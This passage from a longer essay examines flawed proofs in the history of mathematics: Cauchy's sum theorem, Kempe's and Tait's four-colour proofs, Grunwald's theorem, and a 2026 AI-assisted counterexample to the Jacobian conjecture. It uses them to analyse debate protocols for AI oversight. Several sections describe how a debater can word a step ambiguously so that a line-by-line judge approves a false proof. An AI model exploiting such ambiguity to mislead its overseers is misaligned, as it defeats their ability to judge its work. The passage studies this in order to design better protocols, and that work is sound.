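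Abel's footnote drew little response in the 1820s and 1830s. Cauchy published the theorem again in 1833, as Dauben notes in *Abraham Robinson and Nonstandard Analysis*. In 1847 George Stokes in Britain and Philipp Ludwig von Seidel in Germany independently investigated how a series of continuous functions could have a discontinuous sum. Both found that the series must converge in a special way near the jump. Seidel, who called this "arbitrarily slow convergence", found it by analysing the proof. He also suggested notation to track which small quantity depends on which. Stokes distinguished several kinds of convergence on an interval.

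Cauchy returned to the theorem in 1853, after remarks by two French colleagues, Charles Briot and Jean-Claude Bouquet. He now required that the sum of the terms from uₙ up to but not including uₙ′ "always" become infinitely small for infinitely large n and n′ > n. To show that this excludes the exception, he tested sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + …, which is Abel's series with π − x in place of x and so jumps at x = 0.

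Cauchy tested the series by setting x = 1/n, so that x shrinks as n grows. After 10 terms at x = 0.1, the remainder is about 0.583. After 100 terms at x = 0.01 it is 0.621, and after 1,000 terms at x = 0.001 it is 0.624. The remainder approaches 0.6244…, the value Cauchy gave for the area under the curve (sin t)/t from t = 1 onwards. Because this limit is not zero, the series fails his new condition.

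### Why the exception did not lead to the step

"For every x there is an n that works" and "there is an n that works for every x" use nearly the same words, but only the second means uniform convergence. The historian Judith Grabiner wrote that mathematicians in the 1820s had only words, not symbols, for such distinctions, and that "always" could suggest either "for all x" or "for any epsilon".

Abel's notation made the error harder to see. He wrote ω for any quantity that can be made smaller than any given amount. Sørensen rewrites Cauchy's proof in this notation: the change in sₙ is ω, the remainder at x is ω, the remainder at x + α is ω, and so the change in s is ω. Each line looks fine, but the n that makes the third ω small depends on α, and the α that makes the first ω small depends on n. Using the same letter for every small quantity hides these dependencies.

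I would not put the whole delay down to language, though.

Anyone in 1826 could have calculated the figures 22, 230 and 2,302 without new vocabulary. Few had a reason to, because most mathematicians were looking for new results and left the foundations to others.

The word "exception" also meant something weaker than it does now. Sørensen argues that we should take it literally. Eighteenth-century mathematicians worked mainly with formulas, and a formula could hold in general while failing in isolated cases. That would explain why Abel added that there were many such series, which would be unnecessary if one counterexample were enough to refute a theorem. By 1829 the German mathematician Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet was rejecting claims because of a single counterexample, and later in the century this became the norm.

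Abel used both standards. In 1828 he gave a counterexample to a test proposed by Louis Olivier, under which a series converges if n times its nth term tends to zero. The series 1/(2 log 2) + 1/(3 log 3) + … passes the test but diverges. Abel treated the test as refuted and went on to prove that no test of the same general form could work.

### Whether Cauchy was wrong

So far, we have read Cauchy's words in their modern sense, in which x is an ordinary real number and "infinitely small" is shorthand for a quantity that shrinks towards zero. On this reading, the 1821 theorem is false, and Cauchy corrected it in 1853 by adding uniform convergence.

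In 1961 the logician Abraham Robinson presented nonstandard analysis, a rigorous theory that includes infinitely large whole numbers and infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Robinson, and later the mathematicians Detlef Laugwitz and Mikhail Katz, used the theory to argue that Cauchy's infinitesimals can be read literally. On this reading, his "always" means at every x, including points infinitely close to an ordinary number.

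*Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with (1 − x)ⁿ, which is the earlier example with the interval reversed. When n is infinitely large, (1 − x)ⁿ is infinitely small at every ordinary x above 0 and up to 1, but it is about 0.37 at the infinitesimal point x = 1/n. In Robinson's theory, convergence is uniform exactly when the remainder is infinitely small at all such points as well as at ordinary ones.

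This reading explains the word "always" well. The 1821 theorem already required convergence at every x, so if x can only be an ordinary number, it is unclear what the new word adds. The historian Enrico Giusti answered that "always" means a single n must be large enough for every x. *Ten Misconceptions from the History of Analysis and Their Debunking* (2012) objects that the modern definition of uniform convergence needs two variables, whereas Cauchy used only x.

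Dauben argues against the infinitesimal reading. In lectures published in 1833, Cauchy denied that infinitely large numbers exist, because he thought they had contradictory properties. Dauben also argues that if the 1821 proof had been right, Cauchy could have explained in 1853 what he had meant instead of issuing a revised theorem. Bascelli and colleagues reply that they do not credit Cauchy with Robinson's number system, only with steps that match modern infinitesimal methods better than they match the modern definition with N and ε. They also leave open whether he modified the theorem in 1853 or clarified it.

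The infinitesimal version of the proof also has a hidden lemma. Step 3 shows that the change in sₙ is infinitely small for every finite n, but the proof needs this for some infinitely large n. The lemma can be proved in Robinson's modern theory. Cauchy had no such theory, though Robinson found a related principle in a book Cauchy published in 1829.

Lakatos held both views at different times. His doctoral thesis, which Currie dates to 1959 in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, had a chapter on nineteenth-century analysis. *Another case-study in the method of proofs and refutations*, an appendix to the 1976 book, treats the sum theorem, like Euler's formula, as a false conjecture with a "guilty lemma". By 1966 Lakatos had read Robinson and concluded that Cauchy had proved a different theorem and "made absolutely no mistake". He argued this in *Cauchy and the continuum*, which was published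 only after his death, and the better-known book contains the view he had given up.

On both readings, the 1853 theorem covers the same series and is true, but the readings can differ on the 1821 theorem. According to *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022), even Robinson considered the 1821 theorem incorrect as stated if it required convergence only at ordinary points. Laugwitz thought the theorem correct. The 1821 wording does not settle the question, but Cauchy's revision is easier to explain if the original statement was missing something. *A Philosophical History of Infinitesimals* (Kanovei, Katz and colleagues, 2026) continues the wider argument about historical infinitesimals.

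### An ambiguous step before a judge

Suppose Alice defends the 1821 theorem in the three-step protocol from the first section, and Bob challenges step 4, that the remainder is small once n is large. The step follows from convergence if each x can have its own n, but not if one n must work for all nearby x, so Alice wins if the judge adopts the first reading and Bob wins if the judge adopts the second. Alice can word the step ambiguously, defend it in the first sense and use it in the second, so a judge who reads one line at a time may approve every line of a proof of a false theorem.

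Abel's series does not solve this problem for Bob, even if the rules let him present it. Alice can reply that by "converges" she meant convergence at infinitesimal points too, so her claim never covered the series. The judge has to know what she meant before ruling on the counterexample.

The debaters can remove the ambiguity between the two readings that use only ordinary numbers by agreeing who names a number first. Take the series whose first n terms add up to xⁿ. If Bob has to name x first, he says 0.999, Alice answers 2,302, and the remainder is below 0.1. However close to 1 his number is, she can find a large enough n. If Alice has to name n first, she says 2,302, Bob answers 0.9999, and the remainder is 0.79. He can win this way whatever n she names. The judge only has to calculate one power, but Bob must know to insist that Alice go first, and hardly anyone before 1847 seems to have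 noticed that the order mattered.

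## Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem: a true claim with a false proof

The four-colour theorem is the claim that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet or a globe so that countries with a common border have different colours. Each country has to be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point may share a colour. Some maps need all four colours, such as a map of Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg, where each country borders the other three.

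Francis Guthrie, who had studied under the London mathematician Augustus De Morgan, conjectured the four-colour theorem in 1852. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, published a proof. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood showed that one step fails. Because the theorem is true, it has no global counterexamples like those that indicated a problem in the proofs of Euler's formula and Cauchy's sum theorem.

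### The smallest bad map

Kempe argued by contradiction. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Four colours are then enough for every map with fewer countries. If four are also enough for this one, that contradicts the assumption, so no map needs five.

Kempe first used Euler's formula to show that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. We can count the area outside the map as a country and assume that exactly three borders meet at each corner, since the other cases reduce to this one. With V corners, E borders and F countries, 3V = 2E, because each border has two ends. Multiplying Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, by 6 and replacing 6V with 4E gives 6F − 2E = 12. If each country gets a score of 6 minus its number of borders, the scores add up to 6F − 2E, which is 12, because each border belongs to two countries. (A cube has six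 faces with four borders each, and 6 × 2 = 12.) If every country had six or more borders, no score would be above zero and the total could not be 12.

Let P be a country with at most five neighbours. Shrink P to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put P back. If its neighbours use three colours or fewer, give P a colour they don't use. The hard case is when they use all four.

### Four neighbours

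Suppose the neighbours of P are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around it. The red neighbour and every country you can reach from it by passing only through red and green countries form what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain creates no clash, because any red or green country that borders the chain is already in it.

If the chain does not reach P's green neighbour, make the swap. The red neighbour turns green, and P can be red.

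If the chain does reach the green neighbour, the swap is useless, because that neighbour would turn red. But the chain and P form a ring, with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow neighbour on the other. A blue–yellow chain cannot cross this ring of red and green countries. We can therefore swap blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour. The blue neighbour turns yellow, the yellow neighbour stays yellow, and P can be blue. This part of the proof is correct.

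### Five neighbours

With five neighbours, one colour appears twice. If the two neighbours of that colour are next to each other, much the same argument works. Otherwise, call the neighbours 1 to 5 and suppose that they are red, green, red, blue and yellow. Kempe argued as follows:

1. If no green–blue chain joins 2 to 4, or no green–yellow chain joins 2 to 5, one swap starting at 2 frees green for P.
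2. Otherwise both chains exist. The green–yellow chain and P form a wall between 1 and 4, so swapping red and blue in the chain that starts at 1 turns 1 blue and leaves 4 blue.
3. The green–blue chain and P form a wall between 3 and 5, so swapping red and yellow in the chain that starts at 3 turns 3 yellow and leaves 5 yellow.
4. Both reds have gone, so P can be red.

Lines 2 and 3 are each correct for the original colouring. The mistake is to make both swaps, because the first can break the wall that the second relies on. It happens on this map of nine countries, where country 8 surrounds the rest:

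| Country | Colour | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| P | none yet | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 1 | red | P, 2, 5, 6 |
| 2 | green | P, 1, 3, 6, 7 |
| 3 | red | P, 2, 4, 7 |
| 4 | blue | P, 3, 5, 7, 8 |
| 5 | yellow | P, 1, 4, 6, 8 |
| 6 | blue | 1, 2, 5, 7, 8 |
| 7 | yellow | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 |
| 8 | green | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

The green–blue chain 2, 6, 8, 4 and the green–yellow chain 2, 7, 8, 5 both exist, so line 1 does not help. The red–blue chain from 1 contains only 1 and 6. Swapping it turns 1 blue and 6 red, which breaks the green–blue chain at 6. The red–yellow chain from 3 used to contain only 3 and 7, but now it continues through 6 to 5. Swapping it turns 3 yellow and 5 red, so P still has a red neighbour and all four colours around it. Starting with country 3 fails in the same way, with 4 turning red. Making both swaps at once, on the original chains, turns 6 and 7 red even though they share a border.

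The map itself is easy to colour with four colours. P and 6 can have one colour, 2 and 4 another, 5 and 7 a third, and 1, 3 and 8 the fourth.

If we draw a dot for each country and a line for each shared border, this map becomes the Fritsch graph. *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?* (Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues, 2009) reports that the method always succeeds with eight countries or fewer, so no smaller map would serve as a counterexample.

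### Heawood's objection

In 1890 Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published a map of 25 countries on which the two swaps interfere. He explained that "either transposition would remove a red, both may not remove both reds". Four colours are enough for his map, so it was not a counterexample to the theorem, as *Snarks from a Kaszonyi perspective* (2013) points out.

Heawood's map refutes Kempe's argument for the lemma, but not the lemma itself. Taken literally, the lemma says that a smallest bad map cannot contain a country with five neighbours, which is true because there are no bad maps. Kempe's argument with two swaps uses nothing that is special to a smallest bad map, so if it were sound, it would also work on Heawood's map, and it doesn't. A judge who asked only whether the lemma was true would have had to rule for Kempe.

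The dispute ended quickly. According to *The four colour theorem*, an article in MacTutor's online history of mathematics, Kempe himself reported the error to the London Mathematical Society and said he could not correct it. The Belgian mathematician Charles de la Vallée Poussin found the same error in 1896, apparently without knowing of Heawood's paper.

Heawood also proved that five colours are always enough. Kempe's method can show this, because if P's five neighbours have five different colours, one swap is enough to free a colour for P, as in the four-neighbour case. Theorem of the Day explains that a red–green chain and a blue–yellow chain cannot interfere with each other, because they have no colour in common and so cannot share a country.

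Heawood's own proof, which Dirac describes in the 1963 obituary *Percy John Heawood*, is different. Five countries cannot all border one another, so two of P's neighbours do not border each other. Heawood merges those two with P and colours the smaller map with five colours. When he restores the borders, the two neighbours have the same colour, so at least one of the five colours is free for P.

### Why the proof lasted eleven years

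Several capable people read the proof. Arthur Cayley, who had taught Kempe at Cambridge, asked the London Mathematical Society in June 1878 whether anyone had solved the problem. Crilly (2005), in *Arthur Cayley FRS and the four-colour map problem*, says Cayley encouraged Kempe to publish. William Story read the paper before it appeared in the *American Journal of Mathematics*, simplified parts of it, and presented it at Johns Hopkins University in November 1879. The philosopher Charles Peirce, who had attempted a proof in the 1860s, was in the audience.

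Kempe also published two simplified versions of his proof. According to *The Four-Color Theorem*, lecture notes from East Tennessee State University, these versions corrected minor errors but left the fatal one in place. So Kempe missed the error even while revising his own argument.

His standing may have helped. The Royal Society elected him a fellow in 1881, though the nomination, quoted in MacTutor's *Alfred Bray Kempe*, praised his work on kinematics (the geometry of motion), not the map theorem.

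The structure of the argument probably mattered more. The five-neighbour case comes straight after a correct use of the same swap, and each of its two swaps is valid on its own. Cauchy's proof had a similar fault, because he could make either part of the change small but not always both at once. When Dirac retold Kempe's argument, he put the faulty sentence in quotation marks and invited his readers to look for the defect before going on.

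Trying examples would not have helped much either. Gethner and colleagues had five teams program Kempe's method and run it on the nine-country map. The numbering of the countries determines which one the method colours next, so the teams tried all 362,880 possible orders. Four of the programs failed on about 14% of the orders and the fifth on 3.6%. On Heawood's map, where the teams tried only a sample of orders, the average failure rates ran from about 0.4% to 7%. A reader who tested the proof by hand on a few maps would most likely have seen it work every time, and no map would have contradicted the theorem, which is true.

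Nobody seems to have had a particular reason to attack the proof. Cayley did not raise the problem at the Society again, and Dirac writes that it is unknown how Heawood came to the subject.

### Other wrong proofs

People went on offering proofs of their own. In 1885 the German geometer Richard Baltzer proved that five countries cannot all border one another and claimed that the four-colour theorem follows. Wilson explains in *Colouring maps* that it does not, because a map might need five colours for some other reason, just as a ring of five countries needs three colours although no three of them all border one another. In 1886 the headmaster of Clifton College set the problem as a challenge for his school, and three years later the *Journal of Education* printed a "solution" by the Bishop of London.

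Peter Guthrie Tait, a physicist in Edinburgh, became interested through one of Kempe's simplified versions and published his own proof in 1880. His first idea was a good one. Instead of colouring countries, label each border:

- *a* if it separates red from blue or green from yellow
- *b* if it separates red from green or blue from yellow
- *c* if it separates red from yellow or blue from green

Where three countries meet at a corner, their colours all differ, so the three borders that meet there have three different labels. Conversely, any labelling of the borders with all three labels at every corner gives a colouring of the map with four colours.

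To find such a labelling, Tait assumed that any map made from the faces of a polyhedron, with three borders at each corner, has a closed route along the borders that visits every corner once. Given such a route, we can label its borders *a* and *b* alternately and all the other borders *c*. The alternation works because the route has as many borders as corners, and the number of corners is even, since 3V = 2E for a map with V corners and E borders.

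Tait's proof also lasted eleven years, until the Danish mathematician Julius Petersen objected to it in 1891. In 1898 Petersen published a network of ten points, with three lines meeting at each, whose lines cannot have such labels. *A renewal approach to prove the Four Color Theorem unplugged, Part I* (2023) describes the network as a counterexample to Tait's more general claim about networks. It does not contradict the four-colour theorem, because it cannot be drawn on a flat page without lines crossing. William Tutte disproved the assumption about routes in 1946, when he found a map with 46 corners that has no such route. Four colours are enough for Tutte's map, so it is another local counterexample and does not refute the theorem.

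### The repair

Both parts of Kempe's plan survived. The first was a list of four cases: a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. The list is unavoidable, meaning that every map contains at least one of these cases. Kempe then tried to show that each case is reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest map that needs more than four colours. His argument failed only for the country with five neighbours, so later mathematicians set out to replace that case with larger groups of countries.

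Paul Wernicke took a first step in 1904 by showing that a map in which every country has at least five neighbours must contain a country with exactly five that borders another with five or six. Suppose there is no such pair. Each five-neighbour country then has a score of 1 and borders only countries with seven or more neighbours. Transferring ⅕ from it to each neighbour reduces its score to 0. A country with seven neighbours starts at −1 and receives at most ⅗, because no two five-neighbour countries are adjacent, so its score stays below zero. Larger countries end up with even lower scores. The total is therefore not positive, which contradicts the requirement that it be 12.

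We show that a group of countries is reducible by taking every colouring of the ring of countries around it and checking that each one extends inwards, after some swaps if necessary. George Birkhoff did this in 1913 for a diamond of four countries with five neighbours each. Its ring has six countries and 31 essentially different colourings.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the plan in 1976 with an unavoidable list of 1,936 reducible groups, which they later cut to 1,482. Some rings had 14 countries and 199,291 colourings each, and the computer work took 1,200 hours. Their proof also had minor errors, which *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) says they corrected in a 1989 book.

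In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof that used 633 groups. In 2004 Georges Gonthier produced a formal version of their argument, which a proof checker verified in full.

*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest proof. It guarantees many places where a map can be simplified, rather than the one guaranteed by earlier proofs, so large maps can be coloured much faster. It uses more than 8,200 groups. The paper notes that every correct proof so far has used Kempe's swaps and a computer, and that people have regularly published incorrect proofs for more than a century.

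### Rewarding attacks on a true claim

Suppose Alice defends the four-colour theorem with Kempe's proof in the three-step protocol. Bob points to the line that makes both swaps and offers the nine-country map as a counterexample. The judge follows the two swaps on the eight coloured countries, sees that P still has no free colour, and rules for Bob. The judge is right about the proof, but Alice loses even though her claim is true, as she did with √12.

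A debate protocol meant to expose bad proofs has to reward Bob for refuting steps as well as conclusions. If it rewarded him only for refuting the conclusion, he would have to find a map that requires five colours, and he could search for ever because the theorem is true. Philip Franklin proved in 1922 that no such map has 25 countries or fewer, and others had raised the limit to 95 by 1976. Each failed search would have made the theorem seem more likely to be true without testing Kempe's argument. Bob would never earn a reward, so training would teach him to stop looking.

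The 2018 game, in which both debaters may give the same answer, would not have exposed the flaw in Kempe's proof. If asked whether four colours are always enough, two good debaters would both say yes, and neither would gain anything by mentioning that the best-known proof is wrong.

A judge who wanted only the right answer to this one question lost nothing by believing Kempe, and a judge who punished Alice for her proof would have replaced a correct belief with a false one. But Kempe's proof is also a set of instructions for colouring a map, and anyone who followed them on the nine countries above would have got stuck. Tait's assumption about routes would also have misled anyone who used it for another purpose.

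The reply also depends on knowing that the theorem is true, which nobody knew in 1885. The judge then had a convincing argument with an undetected flaw, and could have had an equally convincing argument for a false claim. If both arguments deserve belief, the judge is right about the four-colour theorem only by luck.

Heawood avoided the problem by separating the validity of the proof from the truth of the theorem. He wrote that the accepted proof had a defect and that he did not profess to have a proof of his own, which left the theorem open. A protocol could copy this by letting the judge rule that a claim is unproved, so that Bob earns his reward without the judge having to call the theorem false. Alice would still do badly under this rule, because even if she were honest, she would have had no sound proof to offer until 1976.

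## Grunwald's theorem and the Jacobian conjecture: false claims with short counterexamples

Heawood could never have refuted the four-colour theorem with a map, because four colours are enough for every map. Grunwald's theorem of 1933 and the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, however, are both false, and each has a counterexample that fits on a line or two. Mathematicians took 15 years to find a counterexample to Grunwald's theorem and 87 years to find one to the Jacobian conjecture.

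### A number that looks like an eighth power

The number 16 is an eighth power modulo 7 if x⁸ − 16 is a multiple of 7 for some whole number x. It is, because 3⁸ = 6,561 and 6,561 − 16 = 7 × 935. A factorisation shows where such values of x come from:

x⁸ − 16 = (x² − 2)(x² + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)(x² + 2x + 2)

If a prime p divides one of the four factors, it divides the whole product.

- For p = 3, take x = 1. Then x² + 2 = 3.
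- For p = 5, take x = 1. Then x² + 2x + 2 = 5.
- For p = 7, take x = 3. Then x² − 2 = 7.

For every odd prime p, at least one of the factors has a root modulo p. The factor x² − 2 has one if 2 is a square modulo p, and x² + 2 has one if −2 is. The other two factors equal (x − 1)² + 1 and (x + 1)² + 1, so they have roots if −1 is a square. The product of two non-squares modulo p is a square, so if neither −1 nor 2 is a square, −2 is.

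These solutions extend to higher powers of each prime. For example, 10² − 2 = 2 × 7² and 108² − 2 = 34 × 7³, and the sequence 3, 10, 108 continues for ever. In number theory terms, this means 16 is an eighth power in the p-adic numbers, a number system built from remainders modulo every power of p.

Yet 16 is not an eighth power among the rational numbers, since its only real eighth roots are √2 and −√2. Checking remainders modulo powers of a prime shows this only when the prime is 2. If an integer x is even, x⁸ is a multiple of 256, and if x is odd, x⁸ is odd. Either way, x⁸ never leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 32.

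### Why 16 refutes Grunwald's theorem

Wilhelm Grunwald's theorem is about extensions, which are number systems made by adding roots of a polynomial to a smaller system. An extension is cyclic of degree n if it has n symmetries, all obtained by repeating a single one. Adding √2 to the rationals gives a cyclic extension of degree 2, whose one nontrivial symmetry swaps √2 and −√2.

Every extension of the rationals has a p-adic version at each prime p. Grunwald claimed that if we choose any such versions at finitely many primes, each cyclic and of degree dividing n, then some cyclic extension of the rationals of degree n matches all of them. He made the same claim for base fields other than the rationals.

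Take n = 8. Class field theory, the branch of number theory that studies such extensions, supplies a rule at each prime p for any cyclic extension of degree 8. The rule gives every nonzero p-adic number a value from 0 to 7, and we add values modulo 8, like hours on an eight-hour clock. The refutation runs as follows:

1. The value of a product is the sum of the values, so an eighth power has the value 0.
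2. For a rational number, the values at all the primes, plus one more for the real numbers, add up to 0.
3. The number 16 is an eighth power at every odd prime and also among the real numbers, so all those values are 0. Its value at the prime 2 must therefore be 0 too.
4. There is a cyclic 2-adic extension of degree 8 whose rule gives the number 2 the value 1. It gives 16 = 2⁴ the value 4.

By Grunwald's theorem, some cyclic extension of the rationals of degree 8 matches this 2-adic one. By line 3, none can.

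The corrected result, now called the Grunwald–Wang theorem, takes this obstruction into account. Over the rationals, Grunwald's claim can fail only if n is divisible by 8 and 2 is among the chosen primes. Even then, many choices work. For n = 8, the only requirement is that the choice at 2 gives 16 the value 0.

### Two published proofs and a seminar

Peter Roquette recounts the history of Grunwald's theorem in *The Brauer-Hasse-Noether theorem*. Grunwald was a student of Helmut Hasse, who suggested that he extract the theorem from the methods of his thesis. The mistake was in a lemma from the thesis that the 1933 paper cited, where Grunwald had overlooked that the prime 2 needs special care. In 1942 George Whaples published a simpler proof of the same false theorem.

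At Emil Artin's 1948 seminar on class field theory at Princeton, one of his students presented Whaples's proof of Grunwald's theorem, and nobody objected. Some days later another participant, Shianghao Wang, came to Artin's office with a counterexample to a lemma in the proof. An hour or two later, he had a counterexample to the theorem itself. John Tate, who was there as a student, remembered everyone's astonishment that "a famous theorem with two published proofs" could be wrong.

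Abel's series refuted Cauchy's sum theorem 21 years before anyone could explain which step of the proof failed. Wang, by contrast, started from the faulty lemma in the proof of Grunwald's theorem and refuted the theorem in an afternoon. The lemma fails only at 2, which probably led him to examine extensions at 2.

Before that, tests on small cases would have revealed no error, because the theorem is true for every degree below 8 and for every odd degree. Hasse, Richard Brauer and Emmy Noether had even relied on a consequence of it in their main theorem on algebras over number fields. Hasse disliked the proof because it used too much machinery, not because he thought it might be wrong, and he spent part of the 1930s looking for ways to do without it. After Wang's discovery, he confirmed that the weaker statement the three of them had needed was true.

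Whaples was trying to simplify the proof of a theorem he already believed, so he had no particular reason to test the case where it fails. His proof still looks like independent confirmation, and a judge could easily have treated it that way.

### The determinant condition

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using a polynomial for each entry. One example sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another polynomial map reverses it, sending (u, v) to (u − v², v).

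The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches area or volume near a point. For a map (f, g) of two variables, the determinant is f_x g_y − f_y g_x, where f_x is the derivative of f with respect to x. The example has determinant 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1. Wherever the determinant is nonzero, the map is reversible nearby, because distinct points that are close together have different images. Over the complex numbers, a polynomial that is never zero is constant, so a polynomial map that is reversible near every point has a constant, nonzero determinant.

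If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether the converse is true, and the claim that it is became known as the Jacobian conjecture. The one-variable case is easy, because a polynomial with a nonzero constant derivative has the form az + b, and its inverse is also a polynomial. Functions that are not polynomials can be invertible near every point without having an inverse overall. For example, the derivative of e^z is never zero, but e^z takes the same value at z and at z + 2πi.

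### Proofs of a false conjecture

The two-variable case is older than Keller's question. MathWorld's *Jacobian Conjecture* traces it to Ludwig Kraus, who published it as a theorem in 1884 with a flawed proof. MathWorld lists at least five incorrect published proofs. Beniamino Segre published three. Monash Lens's *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* also names Wolfgang Gröbner among those who claimed a proof. Anatoli Vitushkin found gaps in many of the early attempts, and Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright discussed the errors in several of them in *The Jacobian conjecture* (1982).

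In *Comment on a Paper by Yucai Su On Jacobian Conjecture*, Moh (2006) rejected a later attempt to prove the two-variable case. A journal later published a claimed proof by Wolfgang Bartenwerfer, and then a reply by Brzostowski and Krasiński (2023), *A Note on the Paper “The Cremona Problem in Dimension 2”*, which goes through the proof's errors.

All these critics attacked proofs, as Heawood had, and none showed that the conjecture was false. The growing list of failed proofs didn't settle whether it was false either, since the four-colour theorem, which is true, had bad proofs too.

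### Alpöge's map

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a counterexample on the social media platform X. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5, after another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, asked him about the problem. The map sends (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R), where:

- P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
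- R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

We can check the point (1, −3/2, 13/2) by hand. Here xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2.

- P = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- Q = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
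- R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Changing the signs of x and y leaves P unchanged and reverses the signs of Q and R, so (−1, 3/2, 13/2) has the same image as (1, −3/2, 13/2). At (0, 0, −1/4), the only nonzero term is the z in P.

The determinant takes longer to compute, but the case x = 0 is quick. The derivatives of P, Q and R with respect to x, y and z are then (3yz + 7y³, 8y, 1), (3z + 12y², 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the determinant is 2 × (8y × 0 − 1 × 1) = −2. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) calls the general calculation "tedious but simple".

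Terence Tao explained why the map works in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), two days after the announcement. Each point (x, y, z) encodes a linear expression xs + (1 + xy)t in two new variables, together with a quadratic expression. The map multiplies the two, and P, Q and R are coefficients of the product, apart from factors of 2. At (−1/4, 0, 0), the product is

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2)

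Any of these three factors can be the linear expression, and the quadratic one is then the product of the other two. Each choice gives one of the three points. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for instance, the linear expression is s − t/2. In this encoding, the linear and quadratic expressions never share a factor, so a small change cannot turn one choice into another. The map is therefore reversible near each point, though not as a whole.

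### The checks and the two-variable case

Other people verified the map almost immediately. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician in London who works with the proof checker Lean, says that somebody had already checked it in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) presents a proof in another checker, Isabelle, from work dated 20 and 21 July. The proof covers the determinant, the three points and the absence of a polynomial inverse. It also covers every larger number of variables, because the map remains a counterexample when extended to leave the extra variables unchanged.

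The two-variable case of the Jacobian conjecture is still open. MathWorld reports a 2022 result that any counterexample must include a polynomial of degree 108 or more. If both degrees are below 125, they must be 72 and 108. In July 2026 B. Helali excluded that pair with a computer calculation, which raises the minimum from 108 to 125 if the earlier work did not overlook another pair.

### Why it took 87 years

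Belief in the claim is a good explanation for why the counterexample to Grunwald's theorem took so long to find, but a poor one for the Jacobian conjecture. Harvard Mathematics Department's *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* quotes a 2015 book as saying that mathematicians widely believed the two-variable case but suspected that the conjecture fails in higher dimensions. Arno van den Essen, a specialist, published the essay *To Believe Or Not To Believe* in 1997. *Progress On The Jacobian Conjecture* (2014) praised his attitude and expressed the wish that other researchers would doubt their own conjectures more. Experts had therefore been openly sceptical for decades without anyone finding a counterexample.

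Mathematicians had trouble partly because of where they looked. Much of the work was on two variables, where there may be no counterexample. In more variables, they had simplified the problem in a way that made a search harder. The simplification rests on a theorem, described in van den Essen's survey *Polynomial Automorphisms and the Jacobian Conjecture* (1997), that the conjecture holds for all polynomials if it holds for those of degree at most 3 in every number of variables. Ludwik Drużkowski narrowed the problem further, to maps that add the cube of a linear expression to each variable.

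Limiting a search to low-degree maps can make a counterexample harder to find, because the reduction to degree 3 adds variables. In 1994 Engelbert Hubbers used a powerful computer to classify a family of degree-3 maps in four variables, with 80 coefficients to determine, and found that the conjecture holds for all of them. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) converts Alpöge's counterexample, which has three variables and degree 7, into a homogeneous form with 79 variables and into Drużkowski's form with 90. Nobody had tried to make the 79 as small as possible, so smaller examples may exist, but a map in Drużkowski's form with 90 variables has 90 × 90 = 8,100 coefficients.

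Searching three variables blindly would have been hopeless too. Three polynomials of degree 7 have 360 coefficients in total. Tao points out that their Jacobian determinant can have degree 18, so more than a thousand of its coefficients must be zero. (His post gives 1,299, but the formula he uses comes to 1,329.) Even if we allow only whole-number coefficients from −12 to 12, which is enough for this map, there are 25³⁶⁰ candidates, a number with 504 digits.

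The size of a brute-force search overstates the difficulty of finding Alpöge's map, though, because the map has a symmetry. Replacing x by 2x, y by y/2 and z by z/4 divides P by 4, halves Q and doubles R, and the same pattern holds for any nonzero number in place of 2. Maps of degree up to 7 with this symmetry have only 26 coefficients to choose instead of 360, and at most 36 equations to satisfy. Someone with a computer in 1990 who guessed to restrict the search this way could have made real progress.

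van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, did it by hand. He wanted to know how anyone could have found the map without AI, having worked on the conjecture since 1985. He started with x + x²y + x³z as one of the three polynomials. It factors as x(1 + xy + x²z), and no polynomial in a reversible map can factor, so any way of completing the map with a constant determinant would refute the conjecture. He then assumed that the other two polynomials contain z only to the first power, and chose the simplest option whenever he had a choice. Setting the unwanted coefficients of the determinant to zero led him, after a few pages of school-level algebra and calculus, to essentially Alpöge's map.

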